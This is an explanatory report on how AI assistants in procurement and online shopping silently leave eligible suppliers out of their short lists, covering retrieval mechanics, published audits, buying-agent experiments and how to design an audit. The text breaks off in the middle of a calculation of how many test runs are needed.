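# Silent exclusion of options by AI assistants in procurement and markets

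## What silent exclusion is and why it goes unseen

Purchasing departments, marketplaces and private shoppers use AI assistants to find suppliers and products. The assistant searches a catalogue or the web, and its language model turns some of the results into a short list with reasons. Silent exclusion is the systematic absence of an eligible option from these answers, without notice or explanation to anyone. An "option" is any supplier, product or service that the assistant could name.

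In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a pump manufacturer in Ohio needs an in-state machine shop to make a stainless-steel valve body. Its buyer asks the company's AI assistant for candidates and gets four names, each with a sentence on why the shop fits. A fifth shop, twenty miles away, makes the same kind of part, holds the certificates the buyer needs and has spare capacity. Over the next month the buyer asks several more times, rewording the question and once asking for "precision machining partners" instead of machine shops. The four names change order, but the fifth shop never appears. The four listed shops are all competent, so the buyer orders from one of them and has no complaint, and the fifth shop never learns that anyone was looking.

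### From the question to the short list

A language model can recommend suppliers using only patterns in its training text. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six models with web search switched off and found that they left out many established brands. An assistant that searches a supplier database or the web adds a step called retrieval, in which the system fetches documents or records for the model to read before it answers.

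The buyer's own words may never reach the search engine. In *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a research assistant for climate science, the model breaks each request into search queries and sends only those to the search tool. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers who build search over their own files, shows "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" rewritten as "primary office building height". That rewrite is harmless, but others can settle something the buyer left open. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a real enquiry for a fastener in which the buyer's messages gave conflicting lengths, 35 and 50. A model that arbitrarily picks 35 will search for that length, which excludes any supplier that stocks only 50. IndustryLLM, a model trained for industrial procurement, instead marks the length as unknown and asks the buyer.

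The system then searches for matches. For an internal database, it has already split every document into passages (800 tokens each by default in OpenAI's service, a token being a word or part of one) and converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It converts the query in the same way and scores each passage by its closeness to the query, usually using the cosine of the angle between the two lists, $\cos\theta = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q||d|}$, where $q$ is the query's embedding and $d$ is the passage's. This method can find passages that share no words with the query. In OpenAI's example, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the first lunar landing, although they share no keywords. It scores only 28% against a sentence about eating a moon cake, which shares several. Many systems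 also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings. A deployer can also set a filter, such as one for region, that removes records before the system scores them.

The system then passes on only the k highest-scoring items (the "top-k"). OpenAI's search returns ten results unless the developer asks for more, up to a maximum of fifty. The developer can also set a minimum score, which may exclude some useful results, according to the guide. If the pump manufacturer's database holds three hundred machine shops, every search leaves out most of them, and the model receives no text about the ones left out.

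A second model often re-sorts the first search's results, a step called reranking. CMIP-Forge takes fifty candidates from the meaning-based search and fifty from the keyword search, merges the two lists and reranks the result. Reranking can move a shop from fortieth place to second, but it can't add one that the first search missed. The list may then be cut again. In the version of file search that OpenAI documents for its Assistants product, at most twenty passages reach the model by default. Those passages may cover fewer than twenty suppliers, since several can come from one firm's long brochure.

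Finally, the model writes the answer from the results it has received. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) notes that a search agent reasons only over the results it gets back, not over every candidate the search processed. Asking the assistant why it left out the fifth shop is therefore of little use. If the shop ranked below the search's cutoff, the model received no information about it, so any reason it gives is a guess.

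The sequence is much the same on the open web, except that the deployer controls less of it. Crawlers, programs that download and index web pages, have built the index beforehand. With Google's search tool for developers, the model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results and composes a reply with citations. The queries may not be in the buyer's language. The trade outlet PPC Land reports that in a test by France's competition authority, ChatGPT frequently turned French questions into English searches.

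Suppliers can have few chances to appear in the web results an AI system screens. *Benefit-Targeted Routing and Bounded Revision for LLM-Based Evidence Screening* (2026) describes a research system that covers forty manufacturing capabilities in eight states. It uses three kinds of query for each pair, 960 queries in all, and takes the top ten web results for each query. For any one capability in one state, a shop can therefore appear in only three lists of ten results, and directories and other third-party pages may well take some of those places.

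### What counts, and what doesn't

Silent exclusion occurs when an AI assistant systematically leaves out an eligible option without giving notice or a reason.

Most options missing from an assistant's answer are left out properly, so the first step is to establish which options were eligible. An eligible option meets the buyer's stated need and is one the assistant could properly have named. If the buyer needs a shop in Ohio, a filter that removes every shop in Indiana is working correctly, provided that the buyer really has that requirement and may lawfully impose it. Someone has to define the eligible set before looking at any answers. As Malthouse and colleagues point out, a set compiled from the models' recommendations would leave out exactly the brands that the models rarely or never recommend, and so hide the exclusion being studied. The location filter can also cause silent exclusion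 if the database lists the wrong state for the fifth shop, because the filter then removes that shop along with the Indiana ones.

A single missing mention proves very little, because assistants give different answers to the same question. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) therefore defines "inclusion" as a brand being named in an answer, and counts how often this happens over repeated answers to one query. If a shop has an even chance of appearing in any one answer, it will be missing from about half of them, but it will be missing from ten independent answers in a row only about once in a thousand tries. A run of absences like that calls for an explanation, though calling it "systematic" doesn't imply that anyone intended it. Research on "erasure", the overlooking of people or groups, has a similar idea. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), a meeting summary that omits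 one employee's contribution matters more if others have routinely overlooked that employee before.

A low rank is a different and milder problem than silent exclusion. A shop ranked ninth gets less attention than the shop ranked first, and possibly much less business, but the buyer can still see it and the shop can find out its rank.

Silent exclusion also differs from reasoned rejection. In the manufacturing system just described, the model labels each web page it has read *yes*, *no* or *unclear* on points such as whether the firm itself makes the goods and whether it makes them in the state. It also records reasons for exclusion and supporting quotations. For instance, an office in Ohio doesn't establish production in Ohio. A shop unfairly labeled *no* can contest the label if it gets to see the record, but a shop that never made the top ten has no label to contest.

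Silent exclusion means that an option is repeatedly left out without notice, and it can be justified. If two hundred shops are eligible and the assistant names four, most go unmentioned in any one answer, and some may go unmentioned for months because the same four are better. Showing that a particular exclusion is unjustified takes further evidence.

### Short lists and all-or-nothing visibility

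In its opinion on the market for AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, observed that an assistant typically answers a commercial request with a few options, at least three, in a list, table or carousel. The assistant's publisher (called the provider here) sets the number of options and their layout in its instructions to the system. A user who wants more offers has to ask for them.

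The Autorité also remarked that a web page's visibility tends to be binary with AI, because the assistant treats the page as either usable or not. This fits a top-k cut, which keeps only the k highest-ranked items and excludes even the one just below the cutoff. But the remark comes from a passage on how merchants adapt their sites for AI, and no measurement supports it. It also concerns pages rather than firms, and a supplier with an unreadable website can still surface through a directory, a forum or a price-comparison site. Over many answers, a page's visibility is better described by how often it appears.

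The opinion records opposing views on who loses. One provider told the Autorité that assistants give merchants a degree of equal opportunity, because a small shop can come up as readily as a powerful one if its offer fits the request. Another respondent warned that small firms without the means to negotiate privileged indexing deals risk becoming "totally invisible". Both have a stake in the answer, and the Autorité's own experiment doesn't settle it, because the Autorité tested which websites the assistants cite, not which merchants they leave out. The Autorité accepted that a short list can serve the user well if the offers are relevant, but objected that when the selection criteria are opaque, nobody can be sure that a more relevant offer didn't exist.

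These observations mostly concern consumer shopping. The deployer of a company's internal assistant has more control, since it can set how many results retrieval passes on. It may set that number low because fewer results reduce cost and speed up replies, though OpenAI cautions that answer quality may suffer.

### Why it leaves no trace

Older ways of losing a sale usually leave evidence that the seller can find. A supplier that bids in a formal tender and loses normally gets a letter, and at least knows the tender took place. The owner of a web page on the fourth page of search results can run the search, find the page and see which rivals rank above it, although the Autorité notes that users rarely go past the first page, so being listed there makes less practical difference than it might seem. Malthouse and colleagues contrast this with language models, which give brands no shelf, search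 ranking or platform inventory to inspect, only answers.

The fifth shop has no such starting point. It didn't bid, so nobody rejected it. The buyer searched and compared inside the assistant and never visited the shop's website, so the shop has no record of the question. Online merchants told the Autorité that when customers discover products in the assistant, merchants lose the data on what those customers looked at, even if they get the sale. A merchant that never comes up in the assistant also loses the customer.

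The buyer could notice the omission but has little reason to check, because the answer is fluent and the four shops it names are sound choices. Asking "are there any others?" may help if the fifth shop ranked just too low to be included, but not if the database has the wrong state for it. Only a buyer who already knows the fifth shop, and so needs the assistant least, is sure to notice that it is missing.

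Ordinary quality control is also likely to miss silent exclusion, because it tends to check what an answer contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied an automated judge that compared AI-written clinical notes with transcripts. In actual use, the judge was instructed not to flag omissions. Deleting that instruction didn't help, but adding an explicit instruction to flag clinically significant omissions did. The judge had the transcript to compare against, whereas someone reviewing a supplier short list has no equivalent unless somebody has first listed the eligible suppliers.

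### Who can see what

Silent exclusion involves four parties with very uneven access to evidence. The provider makes the assistant or the model inside it. The deployer puts the assistant to use. The buyer asks the question, and the supplier hopes to be in the answer. The supplier can be an affected party because it lost a chance to sell, and the buyer can be one because it saw a poorer choice than it should have.

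| Party | In the Ohio case | What it can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | The firm behind the assistant | Potentially everything its own servers handle: queries, candidates, scores, answers |
| Deployer | The manufacturer's purchasing department | Queries and citations; retrieved results where the tool offers them; its own supplier database |
| Buyer | The employee who asks | The answer and any citations |
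| Supplier | The fifth shop | Nothing |

One firm can hold several of these roles. When a consumer uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both provider and deployer. Amazon runs a shopping assistant, built partly on its own models, in a marketplace where it also sells products. It therefore has nearly all the evidence and a commercial interest in the outcome.

The deployer can see more than the supplier, though often less than it could. OpenAI's *File search* tool lets a model search a company's files. Its response shows the queries and the files that the answer cites, but it includes the search results only if the developer requests them. A deployer that never changes this setting can't tell later whether the search missed the fifth shop or the model left it out of the answer. This gap is harder to close for open web search. The fields that Google documents for its search tool cover the queries,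 some search suggestions and the cited pages, but not the pages that the model received and didn't cite.

Even a complete log of results omits the suppliers that were excluded. If the assistant searches an internal database, the deployer can identify them by comparing the log with its full supplier list. No such list exists for the open web, so someone has to build one from sources such as trade registers or certification bodies.

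Suppliers have one other way to check. If the assistant is open to the public, the fifth shop can ask it the questions a buyer would probably ask and count how often the shop is named. The answers may differ from what the buyer saw, because the shop is using its own questions, account and location. If the assistant is internal to the pump manufacturer, the shop can't run this test, and the evidence stays with the manufacturer, which doesn't know there is anything to look for.

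## What audits of working assistants have found

Nobody outside the pump manufacturer can test its internal assistant, but anyone can question public ones. In 2026 France's competition authority questioned ChatGPT and Gemini to see which websites they draw on, and a company that advises brands questioned public assistants to count the brands they never mention. Several research groups have also had AI models shop in mock stores. Together these studies provide fairly strong evidence that small and regional firms appear much less often than large ones, but much weaker evidence about how many of those absences are unjustified.

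### Which websites the assistants use

From 20 to 30 May 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions about intended purchases: 100 each on electronics, household appliances and transport, and 50 on hotels and other lodging. A language model drafted the questions and people checked them. For electronics and appliances, the Autorité then used 200 follow-up questions to request priced offers from French retailers. It accessed the assistants through their APIs (the connections that software developers use) rather than the website or app, and required both to search the web.

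ChatGPT's API lists both the websites that the system consulted and the ones that the answer cites, and the two lists differ a lot. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 306 of the 350 opening questions but cited it for only 2. It consulted Wikipedia for 112 and cited it for 7. Retailers did better once the questions turned to prices. In the 200 follow-ups, ChatGPT consulted the electronics chain Darty 68 times and cited it 52 times, while it consulted Reddit for 171 follow-ups and never cited it. (The opinion prints this last share as 48.9% instead of 85.5%, apparently because it divides by 350.) A consulted page didn't necessarily influence the answer, but a supplier who studies only the citations could overlook the forum threads where buyers discuss its rivals.

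Gemini drew on different sites. It consulted YouTube and the retailer Cdiscount most often for the opening questions, and the price-comparison site Idealo for 174 of the 200 follow-ups. For the 100 transport questions, the Autorité counted 42 distinct domains cited by ChatGPT and 112 consulted by Gemini. For the 50 hotel questions, it counted 152 and 276. The two assistants' figures aren't comparable, because ChatGPT consults far more sites than it cites and Gemini's API returns only the sources consulted. Comparing themes within one assistant is safer. ChatGPT cited more than three times as many domains for hotels as for transport, in response to half as many questions.

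According to the Autorité, ChatGPT used many English-language sites because it often turned French questions into English searches. In the one log that the opinion prints, two of Gemini's four searches for a comfortable laptop keyboard are in English. A retailer whose pages are only in French is presumably less likely to turn up in English searches, but the experiment didn't test this.

The Autorité warned that its results have no statistical significance and presented them to illustrate how the assistants behave. The experiment also had no list of eligible merchants, so it can't show that any were missing.

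The Autorité also cautioned that the APIs may behave differently from the websites and apps that shoppers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between the sources displayed by the websites and the APIs. The researchers took 117 real shopping questions from public chat logs and put each one three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, both APIs, and Google Search, which sometimes displays an AI answer. They sent each API request a fraction of a second after the matching website request. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared 12.0% of their displayed domains, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs, the two had no domain in common. The cause is unclear because the websites and APIs may have used different models. The study also compared sources, not products, so the APIs may name similar products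 from different pages. Still, an auditor with only API data should be cautious about making claims about what shoppers see.

The same audit found that repeated answers to the same question often recommend different products. For each pair of answers, the researchers calculated what share of the products recommended in either answer appeared in both. The average was 42% for Google's AI answers, 29% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treats "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Because answers vary this much, a useful audit needs to ask each question many times.

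### Brands that never come up

*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of this kind, analysed about 37,000 runs, each of which put one question once to one configuration of an assistant. The researchers repeated their 215 questions many times. The questions covered 19 sectors, such as business software, professional services and consumer products, and included requests like the best payroll software for a small British firm. The four main configurations were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort. The researchers searched the answers for 533 brands, sorted into five tiers of prominence using sources such as analysts' rankings, start-up directories and company registers.

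For each run, the researchers recorded whether each brand in the question's sector was absent from the searches, the results and the answer; present in the results but absent from the answer; mentioned in the answer but not recommended; or recommended. A brand's surface rate is the share of relevant runs in which it appears, and it needs separate figures for retrieval, mention and recommendation.

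Some runs used one of two outside search tools instead of the assistant's built-in search: Exa, which searches by meaning, or Brave, which searches by keyword. The table gives the main results.

| Tier | Examples | Surface rate in retrieval, per relevant question | Brands that surfaced at least once | Surfaced brands that only Exa or Brave found | Recommended, once surfaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
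| Category leaders | Salesforce, Datadog | 77% | 100% | 14% | 40% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Gusto | 60% | 100% | 16% | 47% |
| Mid-market brands | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 88% | 38% | 35% |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 52% | 60% | 25% |
| Regional firms | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 48% | 56% | 13% |

The columns cover different runs. The per-question rates and the recommendation rates come from Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, which used its built-in search for the per-question rates. The share of brands that surfaced at least once pools every configuration and search tool, so it is higher than it would be for any one assistant. Even with this pooling, 48% of the specialists and 52% of the regional firms never surfaced.

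Stronger models helped only a little. On a subset of 50 questions, GPT-5.4 mini named 7.7 distinct brands per run, GPT-5.4 named 10.6 and GPT-5.5 named 16.4, but most of the additional brands were above the bottom tiers. Anthropic's larger models named no more brands than Sonnet did. In all six configurations of this follow-up test, specialists and regional firms were absent from both the results and the answer in roughly 96–99% of cases.

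### How far to trust the 37,000 runs

The four authors work at Unusual, a company that sells services to make brands more visible to AI systems. The company benefits from alarming figures about invisible brands, and the paper ends each tier's results with marketing advice. This is a reason to check the method closely, and several choices in it overstate how often brands are absent.

The audit's only test of relevance is a matching sector tag, but not every brand in a sector is eligible.

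A regional payroll firm that serves only France therefore counts as missing from the answer to a general question about payroll software, even if it couldn't serve the buyer. In the paper's results, regional firms appear much more often when the question names their home region, which suggests that many of their omissions elsewhere are correct. The specialist tier has a similar problem, because it draws on recent intakes of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and an assistant may have good reason to leave out a year-old company.

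The figure of 37,000 runs also makes the test sound more exhaustive than it was. The test used 215 questions across 19 sectors, an average of about eleven questions and 2,000 runs per sector. A brand that "never surfaced" was therefore missing from the answers to about eleven questions, each repeated many times, and another question closer to its speciality might have found it. Its absence is much weaker evidence than it would be if the 2,000 runs had each used a different question.

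Two AI judges then had to agree before a brand counted as present. Jack and colleagues chose this rule to be conservative about mentions, but any mention it misses can make a brand look absent when it was present. The judges' lists of brands in a run overlapped by only about two-thirds. This hardly matters for Salesforce, which has thousands of chances to be recognised by both judges, but it could matter a lot for a small firm that appeared twice and whose name one judge failed to recognise as a brand.

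In the finding about outside search tools, the 60% for specialists is also weak evidence that built-in search is worse for them. If the three tools were equally good and had equal numbers of runs, a brand that surfaced exactly once would still have a two-in-three chance of surfacing through Exa or Brave, because they are two of the three tools. Rare brands would therefore seem to depend on outside tools anyway.

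A language model drafted parts of the brand list, but repeating the analysis on only the roughly 320 brands that people had curated changed the shares that surfaced at least once by no more than two percentage points. Any fixed list can also miss firms that assistants recommend. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* reports that when an assistant names none of the listed brands, it has commonly named a specialist that isn't on the list. Assistants may therefore name small firms as a group more often than results for the listed small firms suggest.

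The audit also ran on a single day, through two providers' APIs. The drop in visibility from large brands to small ones is probably real, since it is steep and appears in every configuration. The claim that about half of small brands are invisible depends much more on the choices above, and it shouldn't serve as an estimate of how many eligible suppliers assistants silently exclude.

*Who Gets Named*, a 2026 paper on how language models name individuals, cites a fifty-brand study in which three model families agreed on the top brand only 41.6% of the time. The paper gives no breakdown by firm size.

 

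Audits have also found preferences based on where a company comes from. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American entities across more than 2,000 questions, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) found a preference for Western companies in an audit of 1.9 billion data points, with more bias in larger models. Neither study tested whether a search step had left out any suppliers, but a model with such a preference could pass over a supplier from elsewhere even after the search has found it.

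### When every offer is on display

Experiments with AI buyers isolate that later choice. The model sees every offer, and the researchers control what each one looks like, so they can establish causes in a way that auditors of a live assistant can't.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that displays eight products in two rows of four. An AI model looks at the page and buys one product for a typical person. When the researchers shuffled only the positions, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Staplers from Amazon Basics and Arrow never sold, although they were on the page every time.

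The researchers then generated 500 random versions of the page for each of eight product categories, varying positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the model to ignore position made little difference. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, whereas a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its bias from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's share can change suddenly even if its product stays the same. For the same reason, the exact figures for these 2025 models are unlikely to hold for their successors.

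A seller's wording can also affect which product a model picks. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked models to choose between two closely matched headphones or coffee machines, after adding one sentence to one product, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, six of the added sentences won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increases needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the most persuasive wording, a seller could charge about a fifth more than an equivalent rival and still make half the sales. The models also favoured whichever product came first.

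*BiasBusters* (2025) found similar behaviour when seven models chose among software tools that do the same job. Some models kept choosing one provider, and others favoured tools listed early. The strongest influence was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request, and small edits to the description could shift the choice.

In all of these experiments the losing product was at least in view. *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation by Microsoft researchers, adds the search step.

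Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had AI agents buy meals or building work from up to 300 invented businesses, each with its own agent. The buying agent either received the three best-matching businesses or wrote its own query for a keyword search that returned pages of ten results. When given the best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome for customers. They did worse with the keyword search, so they lost more value in finding businesses than in choosing among them.

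Longer lists of search results didn't stop agents from leaving businesses out. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses listed, so a business could appear in the results and never hear from the buyer. Among the businesses contacted, those that replied quickly had a large advantage, because the agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time. The order of the search results had little effect on the stronger models. Bansal and colleagues tested for this effect with three identical businesses, which may be why they found much less position bias than Allouah and colleagues did.

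Choice and retrieval need different remedies. Shuffling the order of offers or removing badges can help a product that the model is shown but doesn't choose, but does nothing for one that the search never returned. In figures from Jack and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 at high effort retrieved category leaders for 77% of relevant questions and recommended them 40% of the time once retrieved, or about 31% overall. It retrieved specialists for 8% of relevant questions and recommended them 25% of the time once retrieved, or about 2% overall. Retrieval accounts for a factor of nearly ten in that fifteenfold gap, and choice for a factor of 1.6. The split is only approximate, because the specialists that are retrieved may be unusually good matches for the question, but it suggests that even well-controlled experiments with displayed offers miss the larger part of the problem for small firms.

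### Whether buyers look further

An omission does less harm if buyers find the missing option themselves. The best evidence on this is a study of consumers, *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), by two employees of Scrunch AI, a company that measures how AI answers affect shoppers. They matched people's conversations with five assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers, studying shoppers who hadn't visited the store in the previous week. After an answer that named a specific product at the store, visits to that product's page within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. On the days when these shoppers did open a product page at the store, they viewed a product from their own answer 44% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a similar answer given to someone else.

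Shoppers then viewed two or more products in 31.4% of these visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. Views of products that the answer hadn't named rose from 1.4 per 100 answers to between 2.6 and 3.5. Their total searching stayed about the same. This extra browsing can help an unnamed product, but only if the store that the assistant named stocks it. The study followed shoppers only to stores that appeared in the answer, so it can't show whether they found stores the answer left out.

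*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), an earlier paper by the same authors, Iannelli and Ai, compares named and unnamed brands more directly. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand, the share who searched for it rose by 4.4 percentage points in the week after an assistant recommended it. The rise was 0.6 points for brands in the same category that the same answer didn't name. The share who visited the brand's own website rose by 2.7 points for recommended brands and 0.3 points for unnamed ones. Searches and visits for the unnamed brands didn't fall, so the measurable harm from omission was a missed gain.

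Both studies are observational, neither recorded purchases, and the company doesn't disclose the size of its panel. They do show why a supplier can't use its web traffic to tell whether an assistant is leaving it out. In the later study, 89% of store visits after a recommendation carried no sign of the assistant, and more than half followed an ordinary web search. A store with few visitors from ChatGPT links may therefore feature prominently in ChatGPT's answers or be missing from them.

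Jack and colleagues simulated 750 four-turn conversations, with one AI model playing the buyer, and found that small brands came up hardly more often than in single answers. The buyer's follow-up questions were mostly about brands from the first answer. A human buyer might be more curious, though, and assistants can also encourage wider search. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, cite research in which tools that suggest further queries led shoppers to consider more products.

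### Purchasing departments

Nobody appears to have published an audit of an assistant used in a purchasing department. The closest evidence comes from the questions about business software in the audit by Jack and colleagues. These resemble questions a company would ask, but they went to general-purpose models that searched the public web. *Magentic Marketplace* used invented contractors, and the browsing studies covered only consumers.

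It is hard to guess which way the results would differ. An internal assistant that searches a supplier database covers far fewer records than one that searches the web, and those records may already include every eligible supplier. But errors in a supplier's record matter more in the database, because no directory or forum page can make up for them. Professional buyers may look further than shoppers, particularly if company rules require several quotations, or they may stop once the assistant has supplied the required number.

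## Designing a test: which options, which questions, how many runs

A purchasing department can audit its own assistant for silent exclusion, though nobody has published an audit of this kind, and a supplier can run a narrower version on any public assistant. Both must decide on the eligible options, the questions and the number of runs, in that order, before seeing any answers.

The deployer can draw questions from its logs. If it saves the retrieved results with every answer, it can measure retrieval as well as mentions and recommendations. A supplier without those records can usually measure only mentions and recommendations.

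### Fixing the eligible set

For the pump manufacturer, the eligible set is every machine shop in Ohio that could make the valve body to the required standard. No single list is likely to contain them all, and each available list has its own bias.

The company's supplier register is the easiest to get, but it mostly contains firms that somebody in the company already knew. Past bidders have shown that they want this kind of work, but they also heard about earlier tenders and thought they had a chance, so shops that buyers have overlooked for years won't be among them. A certification list gives a clear criterion but leaves out capable shops that never paid for a certificate because no customer asked for one. Trade directories cover more firms, though some list only members or paying advertisers.

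Another problem with directories and rankings is that assistants read them too. Jack and colleagues took the top two tiers of their brand list from the leaders named by the review site G2 and the analyst firm Gartner, and they count G2 among the sources the models retrieve. A brand that G2 ranks highly is more likely both to be on the test's list and to appear in the assistant's answers. Firms that no ranking covers are missing from both the list and the answers, so the test makes the assistant look more complete than it is. No one seems to have published a measurement of the size of this bias, for rankings or for supplier registers.

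The deployer can limit the damage by merging several lists and recording which lists each shop appears on. If shops found only on the certification list appear in the assistant's results much less often than those also in a directory, a test based on the directory would have missed the problem. Someone then has to check each shop against the stated need, using evidence from outside the database the assistant searches. Otherwise, if the fifth shop's record lists the wrong state, the error excludes it from both the test and the search.

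The list also needs every name a shop might appear under, including its trading name and web domain. Jack and colleagues ignored names shorter than three characters, apart from a few known ones such as EY and BP, and blocked brand names like "Up" and "Pro" that are also ordinary words. A shop called Precision Machining would need similar care. The tester then dates and freezes the list. Shops that turn up during the test go on the list for the next test.

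Before asking the assistant anything, a supplier can list itself and perhaps ten rivals of similar size with the same certificates. It doesn't need to list the whole market. If none of the eleven ever appears in the answers, the assistant may favour larger firms. If the ten rivals appear regularly and the supplier never does, the cause is more likely to be specific to that supplier.

### Choosing the questions

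A deployer with logs should start with the questions its buyers typed, because generated questions tend to be too easy. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw with two sets of questions. A Google tool generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's own documents, and students supplied 322 that they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 and were typically like "Timetable?". The search put the right page in its top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions, but for only 53–55% of the student questions that had a right page. A purchasing department that tests only with generated questions could easily conclude that its assistant can find its shops, even if the search misses them when buyers type short requests.

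Real questions have a different weakness, in that many of them concern the same few needs. In Warsaw, a single page was the right answer to a quarter of the students' answerable questions. Kucia and Gawlik calculated that returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best search configuration they tested. An assistant that names the same few popular suppliers every time could look just as good on a sample of logged questions. Kucia and Gawlik therefore recommend using both kinds of question, and it makes sense to report the results separately. Their evidence comes from one faculty and a survey, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

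Generated questions can also contain words that a buyer wouldn't know yet. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, compared 77,004 generated search queries with queries that people had written for the same 100 topics. For one topic, a person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while a model wrote a query about prion disease and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms the person would probably learn only from the results. An automatic check flagged 7.4% of the meaningful concepts in the generated queries as this kind of knowledge, and human reviewers agreed with about two-thirds of a sample of the flags. Telling the models to avoid such terms only reduced the problem, while filtering the queries afterwards removed 99% of the flagged terms.

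A supplier that writes its own test questions can make the same mistake. If the fifth shop takes its questions from its brochure, it tests only whether the assistant can find the shop when asked in the shop's own words. Old customer enquiries are better, but they come from people who had already found the shop. It is probably best to ask a few buyers who have never heard of the shop to write down what they would type.

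Replacing one word in a question with a synonym can change an assistant's recommendations about as much as switching to another provider's model. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), two runs of an identical question shared 50–61% of all the brands that either run recommended. The share fell to 29% when the wording changed from, say, "best CRM" to "top CRM" (a CRM is software for managing customers), and to 33% when the identical question went to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. Each assistant therefore needs its own test, with many wordings of each buyer's need.

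When the new wording added a region, another language or a narrower need, the overlap dropped to 13.5%. Much of that drop may be correct, since buyers in Germany and Britain may well need different suppliers. The paper goes too far in treating it as further evidence of instability.

Recommendations also depend on who the assistant thinks is asking. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) opened each question with a sentence describing the buyer, such as a London small-business owner or a procurement executive at a large American company. Overlap in recommended brands was 42–51% when the buyer stayed the same and 22–35% when the buyer changed. The best-known brands mostly kept their places and mid-market brands lost theirs most often, so a test with a single buyer profile is least reliable for less well-known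 brands. A deployer can list its real needs, wordings, regions, languages and job roles, then test a random sample of the combinations.

### Recording which assistant answered

Large tests usually go through the API, which is easier to automate than a website, but a model reached that way may answer without searching the web. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources that assistants cite on mental health, sent 380 requests to GPT-5.4 mini's API with web search available. The model ran a search for only half of the requests and answered the rest from memory. It cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT itself cited 641 in English alone. The Autorité de la concurrence avoided this problem by forcing a search every time, though shoppers' own questions may not always trigger one. Either way, testers should record whether the model searched in each run.

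Because the API and the website can give different results, a sensible compromise is to put a subset of the questions to both. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChatGPT. It compared how much the website and API disagreed with each other against how much each disagreed with itself across repeated runs, and counted only the excess over that run-to-run disagreement as a real difference. All the data was collected within a week so that changes to the system wouldn't affect the results.

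A supplier testing a chatbot through its public website can copy the procedure of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. They opened a fresh, logged-out browser profile for each question, kept the apparent location in one country, and reshuffled the questions before each round. The logged-out ChatGPT site didn't show which model was answering. When asked, the chatbot named GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. In such a test, the date and time may be the only reliable record of which version was tested.

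The deployer can also record the model version, its instructions, the number of results passed on, any filters, and the date of the search index. It should record the temperature too, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Lowering it makes answers more repeatable, but in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against this unless the lower setting is the one under study. At zero temperature, a model always picks the most likely next word, so a shop that normally appears in 30% of answers might appear in none solely because of the test's temperature setting.

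### How many runs

Suppose the fifth shop appears in none of $n$ runs. Its true surface rate could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a complete absence would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

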